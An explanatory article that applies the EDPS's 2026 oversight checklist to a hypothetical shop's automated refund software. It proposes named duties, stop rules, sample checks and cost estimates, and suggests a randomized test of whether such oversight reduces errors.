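The EDPS wrote its May 2026 checklist for EU institutions to assess their own oversight, and says it isn't a formal compliance test. The checklist is also useful as a list of tasks to assign. One part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and the other only to systems that operators supervise and have authority to intervene in.

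| Item on the checklist | Applies to | What it could mean for the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Documented roles, responsibilities and escalation procedures | Any system | One page that names who does what |
| Root-cause analysis after failures | Any system | The refunds manager traces each fault back to something the shop can change |
| Decision logs, and an accessible way to appeal | Any system | Staff can look up why the software refused a customer |
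| Measures of oversight, such as the error detection rate, reported to management | Any system | The operations director sees the figures every month |
| Authority to halt the whole system without reprisal | Systems with operators | Any agent on duty can stop automatic refusals |
| Records and analysis of all overrides | Systems with operators | Agents give a reason when they pay a refund that the software refused |
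| Average reaction time | Systems with operators | The shop measures the time from an alarm to a stop |
| A set sample rate, such as 10% of logs | Systems with operators | Staff check some decisions every day |

Nobody watches the refund software as it runs, so on a literal reading only the first four rows apply. The shop would have named roles and good logs, but nobody would be required to check a sample, and nobody would have clear authority to stop the system. This seems backwards, because sample checks matter most where no operator is there to notice errors. A deployer without operators should give the remaining jobs to someone else, such as the customer service agent on duty.

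The checklist describes root-cause analysis as a step-by-step search for the underlying cause of a problem. Suppose the customer with the shoes didn't get her refund because the courier had introduced a new code for returned parcels, which the software reads as "not returned". The fault affects 120 customers a day. The supplier could fix it by adding the code to the software. The courier had announced the change two weeks in advance, but in an email to someone who no longer works at the shop. Unless the shop gives the courier a new contact, the next change could cause the same kind of fault.

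On accountability, the EDPS asks for "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". It also wants organisations to reconsider their oversight procedures whenever they update the system, because a change in its logic can make staff's earlier training obsolete.

Protection from reprisal matters because many stops will turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose stopping automatic refusals for 12 hours overnight costs the shop €200 in extra work, while letting them continue costs customers €1,800 if the courier fault is real. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above about 11%, so staff who follow this rule may be wrong most of the time. A manager who criticises the first needless stop will teach staff to wait until they are sure.

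Override logs should record the reason for each override as well as the total. If agents paid 40 refunds last week that the software had refused, and 30 of the reasons were "courier record missing", the shop probably has one fault to fix. Forty unrelated reasons would suggest that the software can't handle unusual cases.

An average reaction time can be misleading. If staff stop the system within five minutes nine times but take ten hours one Sunday, the average is about an hour. The shop should also record the slowest response, because the longest delay affects the most customers.

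The suggested sample rate of 10% would mean 240 checks a day, or 12 hours' work at three minutes each. A shop with 20 requests a day would check only two. The chance of finding a fault depends on how many decisions staff check, so a fixed number makes more sense than a percentage. The EDPS also recommends sampling different kinds of outcome, which here means approvals as well as refusals.

Some of the checklist is unnecessary for a decision about a pair of shoes, so the shop can leave it out. The EDPS wants more than one person to oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact, with a documented way to settle disagreements. It also wants rest periods for operators who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

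### A table of duties for the refund shop

The time limits in this table are starting points, which the shop should adjust after a rehearsal.

| Event | Who acts | Within what time | On what record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer questions a refusal | A customer service agent explains it and, if it was wrong, pays | Two working days | The customer's evidence, the outcome and the reason |
| A new working day starts | An agent checks 15 random refusals and 5 random approvals | By noon | The cases checked and any errors |
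| Refusals pass 300 in any 24 hours, or the daily check finds two errors with the same cause | The agent on duty stops automatic refusals | 15 minutes | The times of the alarm and the stop |
| Automatic refusals stop | The refunds manager assigns staff to those cases, while automatic approvals continue | One hour | The number of cases waiting and the longest wait |
| Staff confirm a fault | The refunds manager lists the affected customers, pays them and explains what happened | One working day for the list, five for the payments | Names, amounts and the software version |
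| The supplier finds a fault or plans an update | The supplier's named contact tells the refunds manager | Four hours for a fault, ten working days' notice for an update | The notice and the version number |
| The refunds manager has listed the affected customers | The refunds manager and the supplier find the root cause and fix it | Ten working days | The cause, the change and who made it |
| The fix is ready | The operations director approves a restart once the software passes its test cases | One working day | The test results and the approval |
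| Someone misses a deadline | The operations director reassigns the task | Next working day | The delay and the reason for it |

The courier fault would raise refusals from 240 a day to 360. If it started at midnight and requests arrived evenly, the count for the previous 24 hours would pass 300 at noon, after 60 wrong refusals. The daily check would probably find the fault that morning, because it would account for a third of the refusals since midnight. Even if it didn't, the agent would stop automatic refusals by 12.15 and the shop would owe refunds to about 61 customers.

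If nobody is on duty at night, the software can stop issuing refusals when the count passes 300 and hold the cases until morning. Any agent can stop refusals, but only the operations director can restart them. Some medical laboratories use the same arrangement. Each role needs a deputy for holidays, and the rota should show which of the two is responsible each day.

No one in the table is assigned to approve all 2,400 decisions, so no agent has to take the blame for refusals they never saw. The operations director answers for the whole arrangement, including whether the refunds manager has enough staff to meet the deadlines.

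### Whether low-stakes decisions justify the cost

For the large shop, all this would cost €22,600 a year, or less than 3 cents per decision, though a critic could object that this is more than a few wrong refunds would cost. The daily check takes 365 hours a year. The estimate assumes that the refunds manager also spends two hours a week on these duties, the shop investigates four faults at 20 hours each, and two rehearsals take eight hours each. The total is 565 hours at €40 an hour.

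The courier fault costs customers €3,600 a day, so the arrangement pays for itself if it shortens faults of that size by a total of about a week each year. But most of this benefit goes to customers. The shop keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a refund, at least until customers complain or shop elsewhere, so a manager who looks only at the shop's accounts may conclude that the duties aren't worth paying for.

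The objection is much stronger for a small shop. With 20 requests a day, the same 565 hours would cost about €3.10 per decision, and a fault that wrongly refused one customer in twenty would cost customers only €30 a day. But a shop that size refuses only about two requests a day. The owner can read both in six minutes before the refusals go out, and doesn't need a sampling plan or an operations director. A small deployer should still write down who contacts the supplier when something goes wrong, including when the owner is away.

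A larger organisation can use the same oversight arrangements for several systems. If the shop also automates delivery complaints and discount codes, the same agent on duty can have the authority to stop all three systems, and one rehearsal can cover them.

### How to find out whether named duties reduce errors

The EDPS's checklist includes no figures on whether organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes. Comparing a shop's logs from before and after it adopts the table wouldn't show this either, because a shop that starts checking decisions will record more errors even if the software hasn't changed.

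The supplier with 40 client shops could run a fairer test by randomly choosing 20 to adopt the table while the other 20 carry on as before. It would then plant three faults in each shop's system over a year. The faults would affect only fictional customers. Someone outside the shops would record how long staff took to stop each fault, how many of the fictional customers they identified, and whether they found the cause.

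If 40% of planted faults would normally end within a day and the table raised this to 70%, the test would need about 42 faults in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty shops with three faults each provide 60, which leaves some allowance for results from the same shop tending to be similar.

The supplier should also plant a variant of each fault six months later, because a shop may learn to stop faults faster without getting better at preventing them. If the shops with the table stop faults sooner but the variants get through just as often, the refunds manager needs more power over the software, or a contract that obliges the supplier to fix it. If the two groups do equally well on every measure, the other shops can skip the table and use the time for more sample checks.
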